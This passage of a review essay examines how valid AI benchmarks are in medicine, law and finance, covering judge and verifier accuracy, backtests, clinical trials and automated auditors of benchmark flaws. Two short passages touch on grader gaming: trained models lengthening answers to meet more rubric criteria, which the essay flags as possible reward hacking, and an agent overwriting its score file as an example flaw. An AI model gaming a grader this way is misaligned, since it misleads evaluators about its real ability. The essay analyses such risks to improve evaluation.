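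PRBench has 600 finance tasks and 500 legal ones, with 19,356 criteria in total. Its 182 contributors were experts. Those who wrote legal tasks had a law degree, and those who wrote finance tasks had a master's degree, a CFA charter or at least six years' experience. They wrote questions based on real work, each with a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria. A second expert reviewed each task, and an independent expert later marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree". The independent experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria, which leaves an average of about one disputed criterion per task.

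That is a good result, but approving a criterion is easier than thinking of it. The check can't show how many criteria a second lawyer would have added, or whether that lawyer would have chosen similar weights. To find out, the builders could ask two experts to write rubrics independently for the same 30 questions, then mark the same answers with both sets of rubrics.

To choose a judge, Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and three models mark answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 tasks:

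| Marker | Cohen's kappa with experts | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

PRBench uses o4-mini as its judge because it was cheaper than GPT-4.1 and about as accurate. It agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other. However, this test covers answers from only two models, while PRBench ranks 20. OpenAI makes o4-mini and also GPT-5, one of the top-scoring models. This isn't evidence of bias toward GPT-5, but reporting the judge's error rates separately for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would help rule it out.

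PRBench's "Hard" subset needs more caution because it contains the half of the tasks on which the tested models had the lowest average scores. Unreasonable rubrics also lower scores, so tasks with such rubrics are likely to be overrepresented. The best scores on this subset are 0.39 in finance and 0.37 in law, compared with 0.51 and 0.50 on the full benchmark, and faulty criteria may explain some of the gap.

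### Good enough for training but not for measurement

Developers also use judge models to train other models, rewarding answers that the judge scores highly. A judge used this way is often called a verifier. Plesner and colleagues tested how accurate a verifier has to be by training small Qwen3 models with 12 verifiers. They measured each verifier's precision and recall against three reference judges: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Precision is the share of criteria the verifier marked as met that the reference judge also marked as met, and recall is the share of criteria the reference judge marked as met that the verifier also marked as met.

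The table shows selected results for Qwen3 8B on HealthBench's hard tasks. The reference judges also marked the trained models' answers.

| Verifier | Precision | Recall | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.34 |
| GPT OSS 20B | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 8B (judging itself) | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
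| LFM2 24B | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| No training | | | 0.16 |

A verifier's accuracy matters to some extent, since LFM2 24B was the least accurate verifier and produced one of the weakest models. But Qwen3 Next 80B did as well as GPT OSS 20B despite much lower precision. Qwen3 8B had respectable precision and recall, yet training with it made the model worse, and the researchers couldn't establish why. They didn't repeat the runs under controlled conditions, so small differences may be due to chance.

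The comparison of Qwen3 Next 80B and GPT OSS 20B shows that a verifier can be useful for training but bad for measurement. Dividing a verifier's recall by its precision gives the number of criteria it marks as met for each one that the reference judges mark as met. The ratio is about 1.0 for GPT OSS 20B and 1.35 for Qwen3 Next 80B, so Qwen3 Next 80B would credit a system with about a third too many criteria. On PRBench's finance tasks, it would credit about half too many, but the model trained with it scored 0.45, one point below the best.

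Training can tolerate this leniency because it compares the model's answers with each other. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, and the method rewards those that score above the group's average. If the verifier adds ten points to all eight, the training signal stays the same, but a benchmark score would be ten points too high. A benchmark also compares different systems, and the verifier may inflate some systems' scores more than others'.

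Cheap verifiers save more money in training than in measurement. At the study's prices, marking 1,000 HealthBench tasks costs about $133 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B. For a training run with 96,000 answers, the difference is almost $13,000. Marking all 5,000 HealthBench tasks once with Claude Opus 4.6 would cost about $670, which most companies that want to publish a score can afford.

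The study's own scores also depend on models. The three reference judges all agreed on only 81.5% of 454 HealthBench criteria. Two rubric experts checked 50 of Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts and found no errors, but so small a sample is consistent with an error rate of up to about 6%.

Plesner and colleagues did not test for reward hacking, but one of their results is a warning sign. During training on PRBench, the average answer grew from about 1,900 tokens (short pieces of text) in law and 2,400 in finance to about 4,900, close to the 5,000-token limit. By the end, between 35% and 96% of answers were cut off at the limit, depending on the run. The models may have learned to give fuller advice, or only that longer answers meet more criteria. If the reference judges also favor long answers, we can't tell from their scores which happened.

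### Multiplying the errors of tasks, users and judges

A benchmark of customer service may also use a model to play the customer, which adds another source of error. Caban proposes combining the quality of the tasks (V₁), the simulated user (V₂) and the judge (V₃) in one limit on the validity of the whole benchmark:

V ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

If the three parts lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid signal, at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42% remains. Caban presents this as a conceptual model that assumes independent errors, not a proven theorem.

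The caution is warranted, because the product isn't a true upper limit. Suppose each value is the share of tasks that one part handles correctly. If errors are independent, the share of tasks free of them equals the product, 42%. That share falls to 25% if the errors all fall on different tasks, and rises to 70% if the simulated user and the judge make errors only on tasks that were already faulty. Caban argues that the limit holds even when one company's models fill all three roles and share biases, but shared biases could make errors overlap and raise the share above the product.

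Multiplication would be justified if each value were a correlation between one stage and the next, and each stage added its own unrelated errors. Caban's values are a mixture of other things: a failure rate, a gap between simulated and real users, and a coefficient of agreement. For five benchmark configurations, Caban gives these estimates:

| Configuration | Tasks (V₁) | Simulated user (V₂) | Judge (V₃) |
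|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail, Standard American English speakers | 0.62 | 0.88 | undefined |
| τ-bench retail, African American Vernacular English speakers | 0.62 | 0.80 | undefined |
| OSWorld | 0.72 | 1.00 (none used) | undefined |
| SWE-bench | 0.59 | 1.00 (none used) | undefined |
| WebArena | 0.97 | 1.00 (none used) | not published |

Some of the task values are unreliable. The 0.62 for τ-bench's retail tasks comes from the null agent's 38% pass rate on the airline tasks. Its 6% pass rate on the retail tasks would give 0.94. The value for SWE-bench is based on a claim that better tests changed 41% of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, but Yu and colleagues found 24%. Both percentages measure changes to the leaderboard, not the share of faulty tasks.

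The values for simulated users have a better basis. Caban takes them from a study by Seshadri and colleagues that compared simulated and real customers on τ-bench's retail tasks, with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate varied by up to nine points depending on which model played the customer. Tests with simulated customers understated agents' performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. The mismatch with real customers was 11.7% for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A bank that tests an agent with simulated customers should therefore check the results against real customers from each group it serves.

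Caban's main finding is that none of the five configurations has a suitable measurement of its judge. τ-bench, OSWorld and SWE-bench mostly use fixed rules, such as comparing databases or running tests. Caban argues that agreement between raters is undefined in these cases because there is no second rater. That seems too strong, since an expert can mark the same runs and compare their verdicts with the rule's, as Caban's own procedure recommends. WebArena uses a judge model for some tasks. Caban found no published comparison of the model's verdicts with people's, although Zhu and colleagues, in their detailed assessment, credit WebArena's builders with measuring its accuracy.

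The gap extends beyond these benchmarks. Of 55 papers on evaluation that Caban reviewed, 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement. Caban chose the papers to illustrate different problems, and five had no ratings to report on, so the count doesn't estimate how common the gap is across the field. Until someone measures the judge's error rate, publishing each part's known error rates separately is more useful than multiplying them.

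### When success is profit

A benchmark of trading systems can measure profit instead of relying on rubrics or judges, usually with a backtest, a simulation in which the system trades at past prices. A backtest is valid only if the system has the same information and choices that a trader had at the time.

Language models make this harder because their training data may include what happened next. Text from 2025 probably shows which companies prospered in 2023, so a model trained on it may reproduce those outcomes in a backtest of 2023 rather than predict them. This is called look-ahead bias, and withholding later news from the prompt doesn't remove it. Evaluators can hide company names and dates, but the model may still identify a company from its circumstances. Testing only on dates after the model's training data ends is safer.

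Backtests can also leave out companies that failed. Suppose an investor puts equal amounts into 100 companies. Over the next year, 90 gain 10% and the other 10 go bankrupt and lose everything, so the investor loses 1% overall. If the evaluator uses the list of companies from the end of the year, it includes only the 90 survivors, and the same investment appears to gain 10%. Using the list from the start of the year, including every company that later disappeared, corrects the error.

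This example also suggests a null agent for finance, a program that buys everything on the list and holds it. On the faulty list it gains 10% without any skill, so a trading system that gains 12% has added only two percentage points. Without this comparison, readers can't tell how much of a return came from the system and how much from the market or the choice of companies. The backtest should also subtract trading fees and report the risk taken, because a reckless strategy can do very well for a year.

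Short test periods are harder to fix. Suppose a strategy's true advantage over the market averages 5 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 20 points from year to year. After one year, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 39 points. Separating the advantage from luck would take about 61 years, if conditions stayed the same. Testing many strategies and publishing only the best makes it even more likely that luck explains the result. Among 20 worthless strategies, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes a test with a 5% false-alarm rate.

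Testing a system with live trading removes look-ahead bias and includes companies that will fail later. Akyürek and colleagues mention one such test, AlphaArena, in which AI agents compete in real markets. But a live competition can't run faster than the market, so it takes years to collect enough results to tell a skilled system from a lucky one, and by then developers will probably have replaced the model.

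## Does a sound benchmark predict results in practice?

A trading benchmark can measure profit, which is what investors want, but most medical benchmarks measure the quality of a model's answers rather than the improvement in patients' health that hospitals want. Even if the tasks, answer key and grader are sound, a high score may be weak evidence of what happens when clinicians or patients use the system.

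Checking whether a benchmark predicts results in practice requires evidence from outside the benchmark. Researchers can test the same models on real cases, watch people use the models' answers, and measure what happens to those people afterward. In psychological testing, a test has criterion validity if its scores predict an outside measure of the same thing, as when a depression questionnaire predicts psychiatrists' diagnoses.

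Researchers have studied this question most in medicine, partly because the data are available. Hospitals record diagnoses and drugs under standard codes, so researchers can find real patients who match an exam question. Medicine also has a long tradition of randomized trials, and researchers have compared physicians' licensing exam scores with their later careers.

### Exam questions and patient records

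In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) compared MedQA, a benchmark based on medical board exams, with records from a large academic hospital. For each question, they took the correct drug or diagnosis and found ten patient notes in which a physician's assessment and plan included it. They then tested seven models on both the questions and the notes. The last column of the table covers only notes matched to questions that the model had answered correctly.

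| Model | MedQA | Patient records | Records, after a correct MedQA answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% |

Every model scored lower on the real notes than on MedQA. Alaa and colleagues call the correlation between the two scores modest, but the figures in the table give −0.06, which is practically none. With only seven models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.7, so the study is too small to show whether MedQA ranks models correctly. GPT-4 also often gave no answer on the real notes, so its low score there may partly reflect caution rather than lack of knowledge.

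Alaa and colleagues conclude that a correct exam answer does little to predict success on similar patients, because the figures in the last column are only slightly higher than the overall figures in the column before it. This comparison probably understates the link, since the overall figures include the same successes. If the overall figures cover all the matched records, the models were right on an average of 45% of records when they had answered the matching exam question correctly, and about 23% when they had answered it wrong. The exam questions therefore gave some indication of which conditions a model could handle, even though they didn't produce a useful ranking.

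The scores were probably lower partly because MedQA lists possible answers and a patient record doesn't. The models' MedQA scores fell as the number of options grew, and Bedi and colleagues' altered exam questions also suggested that models depend on the options. Compared with MedQA, the hospital notes also mentioned far more medical concepts, many of them irrelevant to the decision, and involved more treatment decisions.

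The comparison also has weaknesses. The reference answer is what the physician wrote, and another physician might disagree with it. Matching cases by their answers may pair patients who have little in common except the drug they received, and Alaa and colleagues acknowledge that there may be better ways to find similar cases.

More recent models also do much better on tests of knowledge than on realistic cases. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, ten models scored between 0.975 and 0.997 on guideline knowledge but only between 0.182 and 0.447 on real-world laboratory scenarios. In those scenarios, they were fairly good at identifying the relevant clinical information (0.770 on average) but poor at matching it to evidence (0.165) or making recommendations (0.160). The models also ranked differently at different levels of the benchmark, so a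 hospital that chose a model by its guideline score could easily choose the wrong one.

### When people use the answers

Tests on real records still leave out the user. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) discusses a randomized study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026). The task in the study was to identify a patient's condition, such as meningitis, and decide what to do, such as manage it at home or go to the hospital. Three physicians wrote the cases and four others reviewed them.

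The models alone, given all the facts in a single prompt, identified the condition 95% of the time and chose the right action 56% of the time. Members of the public who discussed the cases with a model did so 34% and 44% of the time, no better than people without a language model.

Physicians may also gain less from a model than its own score suggests. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 physicians worked through diagnostic cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to a model and 74% for those with only conventional resources. That difference could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access to it.

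### Task assumptions and outcome assumptions

Raman and colleagues argue that such gaps come from unstated assumptions about how people will use a model, and that better benchmarks can address only some of them. A task assumption is that the benchmark's prompts and conversations resemble those in real use. Researchers can test it by comparing them with real conversations. An outcome assumption is that a good answer leads to a good result. Researchers can't test this from conversations alone, because the result depends on what the user does next and what happens to the patient.

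To show how much each kind matters, Raman and colleagues relaxed the assumptions of the Nature Medicine study one at a time:

| Test | Condition correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Physicians' full description, single prompt | 95% |
| Users' own description, single prompt | 83% |
| Users' own description, full conversation | 64% |
| Result with real users in the randomized study | 34% |

They attribute the first 31 points of the fall to task assumptions and the last 30 to outcome assumptions. If they are right, a benchmark with realistic conversations would close about half the gap, and explaining the rest would require studying users.

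However, the even split depends on the order of the steps. Suppose users reach the right answer only when the model does, and then only 53% of the time (34 out of 64). Adding real users first would then have lowered the score from 95% to about 50%, with 45 points due to outcome assumptions and 16 to task assumptions. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that the order can matter and intend the method as a rough guide to which assumptions to test first. They also analyze only the success rate for identifying the condition. The models on their own were wrong about what to do 44% of the time, and that decision probably matters more to a patient's safety.

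One proposed remedy is staged evaluation. Benchmark builders first publish a BenchmarkCard, a short document that states who wrote the tasks, whether each prompt contains all the facts, whether the model or a person makes the decision, and what the score measures. A hospital compares the card with its own plans, then collects a small sample of real conversations to test the task assumptions. If performance drops, the hospital improves the model or the test before moving on. It then ranks the outcome assumptions by importance and existing evidence, and runs user studies or randomized trials on the important ones that lack evidence.

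If earlier studies show that patients nearly always follow a model's advice about going to the hospital, testing the advice may be enough. If patients often ignore it, the hospital has to measure what they decide. Checking earlier studies first saves money because the hospital then runs expensive studies only on the most doubtful assumptions.

A small gap between evaluation and use means only that the benchmark score accurately predicts results in practice. A model that gives the right advice 56% of the time, to patients who always follow it, has no gap and is still a poor adviser. Raman and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that practitioners can safely deploy a system once the remaining gap is small. BenchmarkCards are also untested, as they note.

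They suggest extending the approach to law and finance, where decisions also affect people or markets. For a tool that reviews contracts, a task assumption might be that the benchmark's contracts are as long and messy as a law firm's. An outcome assumption might be that lawyers act on the tool's warnings and that doing so prevents disputes. A firm could compare its contracts with the benchmark's in a week, but it might wait years to learn whether the warnings prevented disputes.

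### Surrogate outcomes

Raman and colleagues compare benchmark scores to surrogate outcomes in drug trials, which are quicker measures that stand in for the outcomes that matter to patients. For example, a trial of a heart drug may measure blood pressure because waiting for strokes would take too long. Raman and colleagues note that regulators accept surrogates that researchers have validated.

Correlation with an outcome isn't enough to validate a surrogate. Patients with lower blood pressure may have fewer strokes, but a particular drug could lower blood pressure without preventing strokes. Likewise, clinics that give better care may write better notes, but an AI system that improves the notes won't necessarily improve the care.

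*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of such a surrogate at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a care plan for each patient, then received feedback from a language model and could revise the plan. Academic physicians who later reviewed the plans on paper preferred the assisted versions. But physicians at the clinics, who examined and treated the same patients, saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests also showed no significant increase in the detection of the conditions tested.

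How the health workers used the advice may help explain this. Abaluck and colleagues found that the workers followed recommendations that matched the on-site physician's decisions only slightly more often than ones that didn't.

A larger trial in Kenya measured patients' health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care, to work with or without automatic advice from GPT-4o (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits with unresolved symptoms, a need for emergency care and missed diagnoses.

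Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits rated diagnoses, treatment plans and notes higher when clinicians had the AI system. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an earlier study in the same clinic network, also found that reviewers considered fewer diagnoses likely incorrect with AI (23.2%) than without it (26.5%). In the trial, however, treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI and 2.0% of the other patients. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95% interval of 0.55 to 1.08 includes 1, which would mean no difference.

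The better ratings may partly reflect the system's writing, since clinicians could copy its suggestions into their notes. A modest benefit to patients is still possible, but the trial makes a large one unlikely. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, and their results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

It also shows that a model's good advice may not fully reach the patient. In 1,000 cases where the system had raised its most serious alert, experts rated 92% of its advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of those cases and partly in another 57%. A benchmark could have measured the quality of the advice, but not whether clinicians would use it.

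A hospital also cannot assume that clinicians will filter out bad advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes a review of 1,469 records from Kenyan clinics. The model's guidance was consistent with local guidelines in 99% of cases, yet clinicians left 62% of notes unchanged. The reviewers found harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes.

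### What MedCheck found in 56 benchmarks

Few medical benchmarks come with evidence of this kind. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedCheck, a checklist of 46 criteria covering a benchmark's design, data, grading methods, validity and maintenance, and applies it to 56 medical benchmarks, including MedQA, HealthBench and MedCalc-Bench. A benchmark scores 0 for each criterion it doesn't meet, 1 for each it partly meets and 2 for each it fully meets. GPT-4o proposed scores from the published documents, and three language-technology researchers with experience in clinical informatics checked and corrected them.

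One criterion is whether benchmark scores correlate with clinical performance. Only one of the 56 benchmarks had any data on this, and Chen and colleagues describe that analysis as preliminary. Another 28 had only a theoretical discussion of the link.

The published percentages for this criterion don't match the counts. Chen and colleagues report that 45% of the benchmarks ignored the question, 53% discussed it in theory and 2% had data. But 28 of the 56 benchmarks discussed it in theory, which is 50%, and one had data, which leaves 27, or 48%, that ignored it. The published percentages would fit a total of 53, which also appears elsewhere in the paper. The main finding is the same with either total, since only one benchmark had data.

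Other figures in MedCheck conflict too. For example, the main text reports that 91% of benchmarks don't evaluate whether a model can handle uncertainty, while the appendix reports that 75% don't consider uncertainty and another 21% only mention its importance. MedCheck therefore shows which checks are rare more reliably than it shows how rare they are. It also relies on public documents, so it could miss unpublished validation studies.

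The missing studies could be inexpensive. Alaa and colleagues propose that hospitals use their own computers to test models on public benchmarks and matched patient cases, then publish only the comparison. Researchers could learn how well a benchmark predicts performance at several hospitals without seeing patient records.

### The case for relying on benchmarks

Trials are slow compared with how quickly models change. The Kenyan trial tested a May 2025 version of GPT-4o, and its results appeared in June 2026, after developers had released much stronger models. Agweyu and colleagues describe the results as a snapshot rather than a fixed estimate of what such systems can do.

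Trials also need many patients to detect small benefits. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in rare events such as hospitalization and death could take more than 100,000 patients. With a similar design, detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.8% would take more than 200,000. No developer could run such a trial for every new model. Alaa and colleagues expect benchmarks to remain the easiest way to compare models.

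Some of a trial's findings may still apply after the model is replaced, though. If clinicians ignored advice because they were busy or the alerts were easy to dismiss, a more accurate model won't necessarily change that, although it might if they ignored the advice because they didn't trust the old model.

Defenders of benchmarks can also argue that a buyer choosing between two systems needs to know only which one is better, not exactly how well each will perform. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) makes this case for ImageNet, a well-known test of image recognition. ImageNet scores don't reliably predict error rates on other image tasks, but models that score higher on ImageNet also tend to do better on those tasks.

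There is little evidence that a sound medical benchmark predicts results in practice. Chen and colleagues found that three models ranked in the same order on MedQA and on a set of JAMA clinical cases. Two unrelated tests would agree on the order of three models one time in six, and the JAMA cases are themselves a written test rather than clinical practice. Outside medicine, *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found that a model's rank on commonsense benchmarks typically differed by six or seven places from its rank on the practical tasks tested.

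Even when a benchmark correctly ranks two systems by the quality of their advice, the lower-ranked system can produce better results if users follow its advice more often. Suppose system A gives the right advice in 90% of cases and system B in 80%, but B gives better explanations, so users follow its correct advice 60% of the time, compared with 40% for A. If users succeed only by following correct advice, B's users succeed in 48% of cases and A's in 36%. A study with a few dozen users per system might reveal a difference in how often people follow the advice, long before a trial could measure the effects on their health.

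Even a reliable ranking of AI systems leaves out the option of using none. In the Nature Medicine study, people without a language model did as well as those who had one, so choosing the top-ranked model might not have helped them. A user study should therefore include a group that works without AI, just as a benchmark includes a null agent.

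## How well have the checks themselves been tested?

Few buyers can run their own trials, so most will keep relying on benchmarks and on the checks that look for flaws in them. Those checks miss some real flaws and report some that don't exist. Researchers have measured how often several automated auditors make these mistakes, mostly on coding and science benchmarks.

### How to test an auditor

Researchers test an auditor against a known-defect set, a list of flaws that a benchmark's authors or outside experts have already confirmed. They run the auditor on the unrepaired benchmark and compare its findings with the list. Recall is the share of the listed flaws that the auditor found. Precision is the share of its findings that are real, which researchers often estimate as the share that match the list.

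Deciding what counts as a match takes judgment. One task in BixBench, a set of bioinformatics problems, asks for a comparison of gene activity in disease and control samples. The reference solution adjusts for sex, but the original question didn't mention that adjustment. Under strict matching, an auditor gets credit only if it identifies the missing adjustment. Partial matching also gives credit for a vaguer finding in the right area, such as that the question doesn't specify the statistical method. A vague finding can still lead an expert to the flaw, but the expert has to work out exactly what is wrong.

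The choice of model to do the matching also affects results more under strict matching than under partial matching. Tu and colleagues pooled the findings of five models running BenchGuard and had a language model compare these with 24 flaws that experts had corrected in BixBench. Under strict matching, the pooled findings covered 20, 19 or 17 of the flaws, depending on which of three models made the comparison. Under partial matching, they covered 23 or 24.

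### Recall and precision of two auditors

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues tested Auto Benchmark Audit on three sets of known defects and compared it with BenchGuard on two of them. Both tools used Claude Opus 4.6. The figures for partial matches include the strict matches.

| Benchmark (known flaws) | Auditor | Recall, strict | Recall, partial | Precision, strict | Precision, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
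| Terminal-Bench 2 (21) | Auto Benchmark Audit | 66.7% | 81.0% | 58.3% | 70.8% |
| BixBench (24) | Auto Benchmark Audit | 62.5% | 79.2% | 50.0% | 71.4% |
| BixBench (24) | BenchGuard | 54.2% | 79.2% | 38.7% | 67.7% |
| ScienceAgentBench (12) | Auto Benchmark Audit | 83.3% | 91.7% | 40.7% | 51.9% |
| ScienceAgentBench (12) | BenchGuard | 83.3% | 91.7% | not reported | 58.1% |

These sets are small. Auto Benchmark Audit leads in strict recall on BixBench by two flaws (15 against 13), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Its 66.7% recall on Terminal-Bench 2 is compatible with a true recall from about 45% to 83%.

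The sets also differ in quality. The Terminal-Bench 2 flaws are good evidence because they come from repairs that the maintainers had proposed without seeing the audit, although Wang, Bianchi and colleagues excluded four repairs to resources or reference solutions. The BixBench flaws come from independent experts, but 21 of the 24 are gaps in the questions and none is a fault in a grading script, so BixBench offers little evidence on how well either auditor finds grader faults.

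ScienceAgentBench's list of 12 confirmed flaws is the weakest test of recall. BenchGuard found all 12 before the benchmark's developers confirmed them, so the list can't include a flaw that BenchGuard missed. Auto Benchmark Audit wasn't used to make the list, so its result is somewhat more informative, but the list still contains only flaws that an AI auditor could find.

The precision figures could be too low because no list of known faults is complete. In one BixBench task, the reference solution drops two samples with no mention of this in the question. All five models running BenchGuard noticed this, but the experts hadn't listed it, so a correct finding counted as a false alarm. When Truong and colleagues used their statistics to direct a new review of GSM8K, the expert found 16 invalid questions that an earlier revision had missed. Some of these may be grading faults, which the earlier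 reviewers weren't looking for.

BenchGuard's precision figure could also be too high, because it covers only tasks with a known flaw. On BixBench, Opus 4.6 reported 31 findings on the 17 tasks that experts had revised and 35 on the remaining 33 tasks. Of these 66 findings, 21 (32%) at least partly matched a known flaw. Tu and colleagues reviewed the other 45 and considered five strong candidates for real flaws, which would raise the share to 39%. Most of the rest were general complaints about grading, objections to defensible scientific choices, or minor clarifications. An expert can dismiss many of these quickly, and reviewing all the unmatched findings from the five models took under an hour.

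Checking findings by hand avoids the problem of incomplete lists. Reviewers examined 56 major findings from Auto Benchmark Audit's static mode, which reads only the task files. They fully confirmed 73% (with a margin of error of about 12 points) and at least partly confirmed 91%. For 30 minor findings, the figures were 63% and 83%. For 25 major findings on SWE-bench Verified, where the auditor could also read recorded runs, they were 92% and 96%. Reviewers who start from the auditor's argument may be inclined to accept it.

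A review of an auditor's findings can't measure recall, because it leaves out the tasks that the auditor passed as sound. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified allows a rough check, since its engineers found serious flaws in 82 tasks. Auto Benchmark Audit's static mode found major flaws in 21 of the 500 tasks, so it rated at most 26% of OpenAI's 82 as major. Including the 36 tasks with minor flaws raises that maximum to 70%. The two audits may define a serious flaw differently, and OpenAI's engineers concentrated on tasks that a model had failed. The comparison still matters because the published flaw rates for medicine and other fields also come from static mode, whereas the 66.7% recall on Terminal-Bench 2 comes from audits that included recorded runs.

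### Naming the true cause

An auditor can also appear to find flaws that it hasn't understood. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?*, presented at ICML in 2026, describes Task Verification Bench, which gives an auditor the original version of a coding benchmark task and tests whether it can identify the flaw that the builders acknowledged when they released an updated version. GPT-5.4, working in OpenAI's Codex coding software, found 35% to 60% of these flaws in SWE-bench and two separate groups of Terminal-Bench tasks.

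Crediting an auditor for calling a flawed task defective, without checking its reason, overstated detection by up to 54 percentage points. Suppose an auditor examines 100 flawed tasks and calls 90 of them defective, but gives the right reason for only 36. Its recall is 90% if only the verdict counts and 36% if the reason must also be right. An auditor that called every task defective would have perfect recall on verdicts alone, so it serves as a null agent for testing auditors.

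The 35–60% isn't directly comparable with Auto Benchmark Audit's 66.7% because the models and flaws were different, but both results suggest that an auditor working alone on a coding benchmark will miss a third or more of the known flaws. Such an audit can still help decide which tasks an expert should review first, but an audit that finds no flaws is only weak evidence that the benchmark is sound.

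More information didn't always help. When GPT-5.4 had access to the benchmark's own testing software, it tended to attribute failures to its own code, even when the benchmark caused them. Gemini mostly avoided this mistake. A similar tendency would be a serious weakness in a medical audit, where the auditor may have to conclude that its own diagnosis is right and the answer key is wrong.

### Would the results hold in medicine, law or finance?

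None of these tests of automated auditors used a benchmark from medicine, law or finance, and other collections of known flaws also come mostly from computing. *VerifierBench* (2026), for example, documents grader defects in 45 tasks from benchmarks for coding, command-line work and the use of software functions. In 35 of them, the program that reads the test results counts skipped tests as passed. An auditor that detected only this fault could score 78% on the set, so test designers should count distinct causes as well as tasks. *BenchMarker* (2026), a tool that looks for flaws in multiple-choice questions, was checked against human judgments, but mainly on questions about science, mathematics and common sense.

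Medicine has some evidence on the checks' precision but little on their recall. Clinicians reviewed the medical questions that Truong and colleagues' statistics had flagged, but the 84% precision is the best result among nine benchmarks and may not come from a medical one. In Ye and colleagues' review of MedCalc-Bench, physicians examined 50 cases chosen because two answer keys conflicted widely. They matched the original key in only 10, so about 80% of those flags seem to have been justified. Physicians didn't look for flaws among the cases where the two keys agreed.

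Researchers could build known-defect sets for testing an auditor from the physicians' 50 answers, the script errors that Krohn-Grimberghe found in MedCalc-Bench, and the wrong reference answers that a lawyer identified in LegalBench.PT. There is less material from finance. One of the nine benchmarks that Truong and colleagues examined, ThaiExam, includes questions from exams for investment professionals, but the expert who reviewed it was chosen for knowing Thai.

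The check flagged major flaws in 41.5% of medical tasks, but this rate is hard to interpret because the check hasn't been tested in medicine. If the 73% precision from the manual review held for medical tasks, the rate would be about 30%. At 50% precision, it would be about 21%.

This calculation is only an illustration, because it applies a precision measured per finding to a flaw rate measured per task. Auto Benchmark Audit reported 3,314 major findings on 1,664 medical tasks, or about two per task, and a task is flawed if even one of its findings is real. Suppose every flagged task had two findings, each with an independent 50% chance of being real. Then 75% of flagged tasks would be flawed, and the flaw rate would be 31% instead of 21%. But when the auditor misreads a whole task, both findings are probably wrong, so errors of this kind would bring the rate back toward 21%.

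The calculation also leaves out flaws the auditor missed. If one in ten of the unflagged medical tasks had a major flaw, the true rate would be about six percentage points higher. Clinicians could narrow the uncertainty by reviewing a random sample of 100 flagged tasks and 100 unflagged ones. The first sample would show, to within about ten percentage points, what share of flagged tasks are really flawed, and the second would give a rough estimate of how many flaws the auditor misses.

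### Which flaws should be easy to find in a new field

Until someone runs such tests, we can only infer how well an auditor would find each flaw in another field from the nature of the flaw. Flaws in the software around a task should look much the same in a hospital simulation as in a coding test. Flaws in the grading logic or the answer key are harder to find because the auditor may need to know the subject.

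| Flaw | Example in a medical benchmark | What the auditor needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent can overwrite the file that holds its score. | Software |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has administrator rights over the records system. | Mostly software |
| Leaked answers | The patient record includes the final diagnosis. | Software, and sometimes medicine |
| Faulty grading logic | The grader rejects a drug's brand name when the key has its generic name. | Both |
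| Wrong answer key | The reference treatment is out of date. | Medicine |

The categories overlap. A program can search a patient record for the name of the disease, but it takes a clinician to notice that the medication list includes a drug prescribed only for that disease. Some grading faults can be found without medical knowledge, such as a grader that records a pass when it crashes. Many medical and legal benchmarks are plain question sets, where isolation and permissions hardly matter and a sound answer key matters more.

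BixBench provides some support for this inference. The flaws that BenchGuard's five models identified only partly involved conventions of the field, and the models were better at noticing contradictions between the files. But a flaw that looks the same in every field isn't necessarily easy to find by reading. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* concludes that AI auditors are useful for flaws in a task's text, but that flaws in the infrastructure still require human experts. An attack like BenchJack's is probably a better test for isolation failures than another review of the code.

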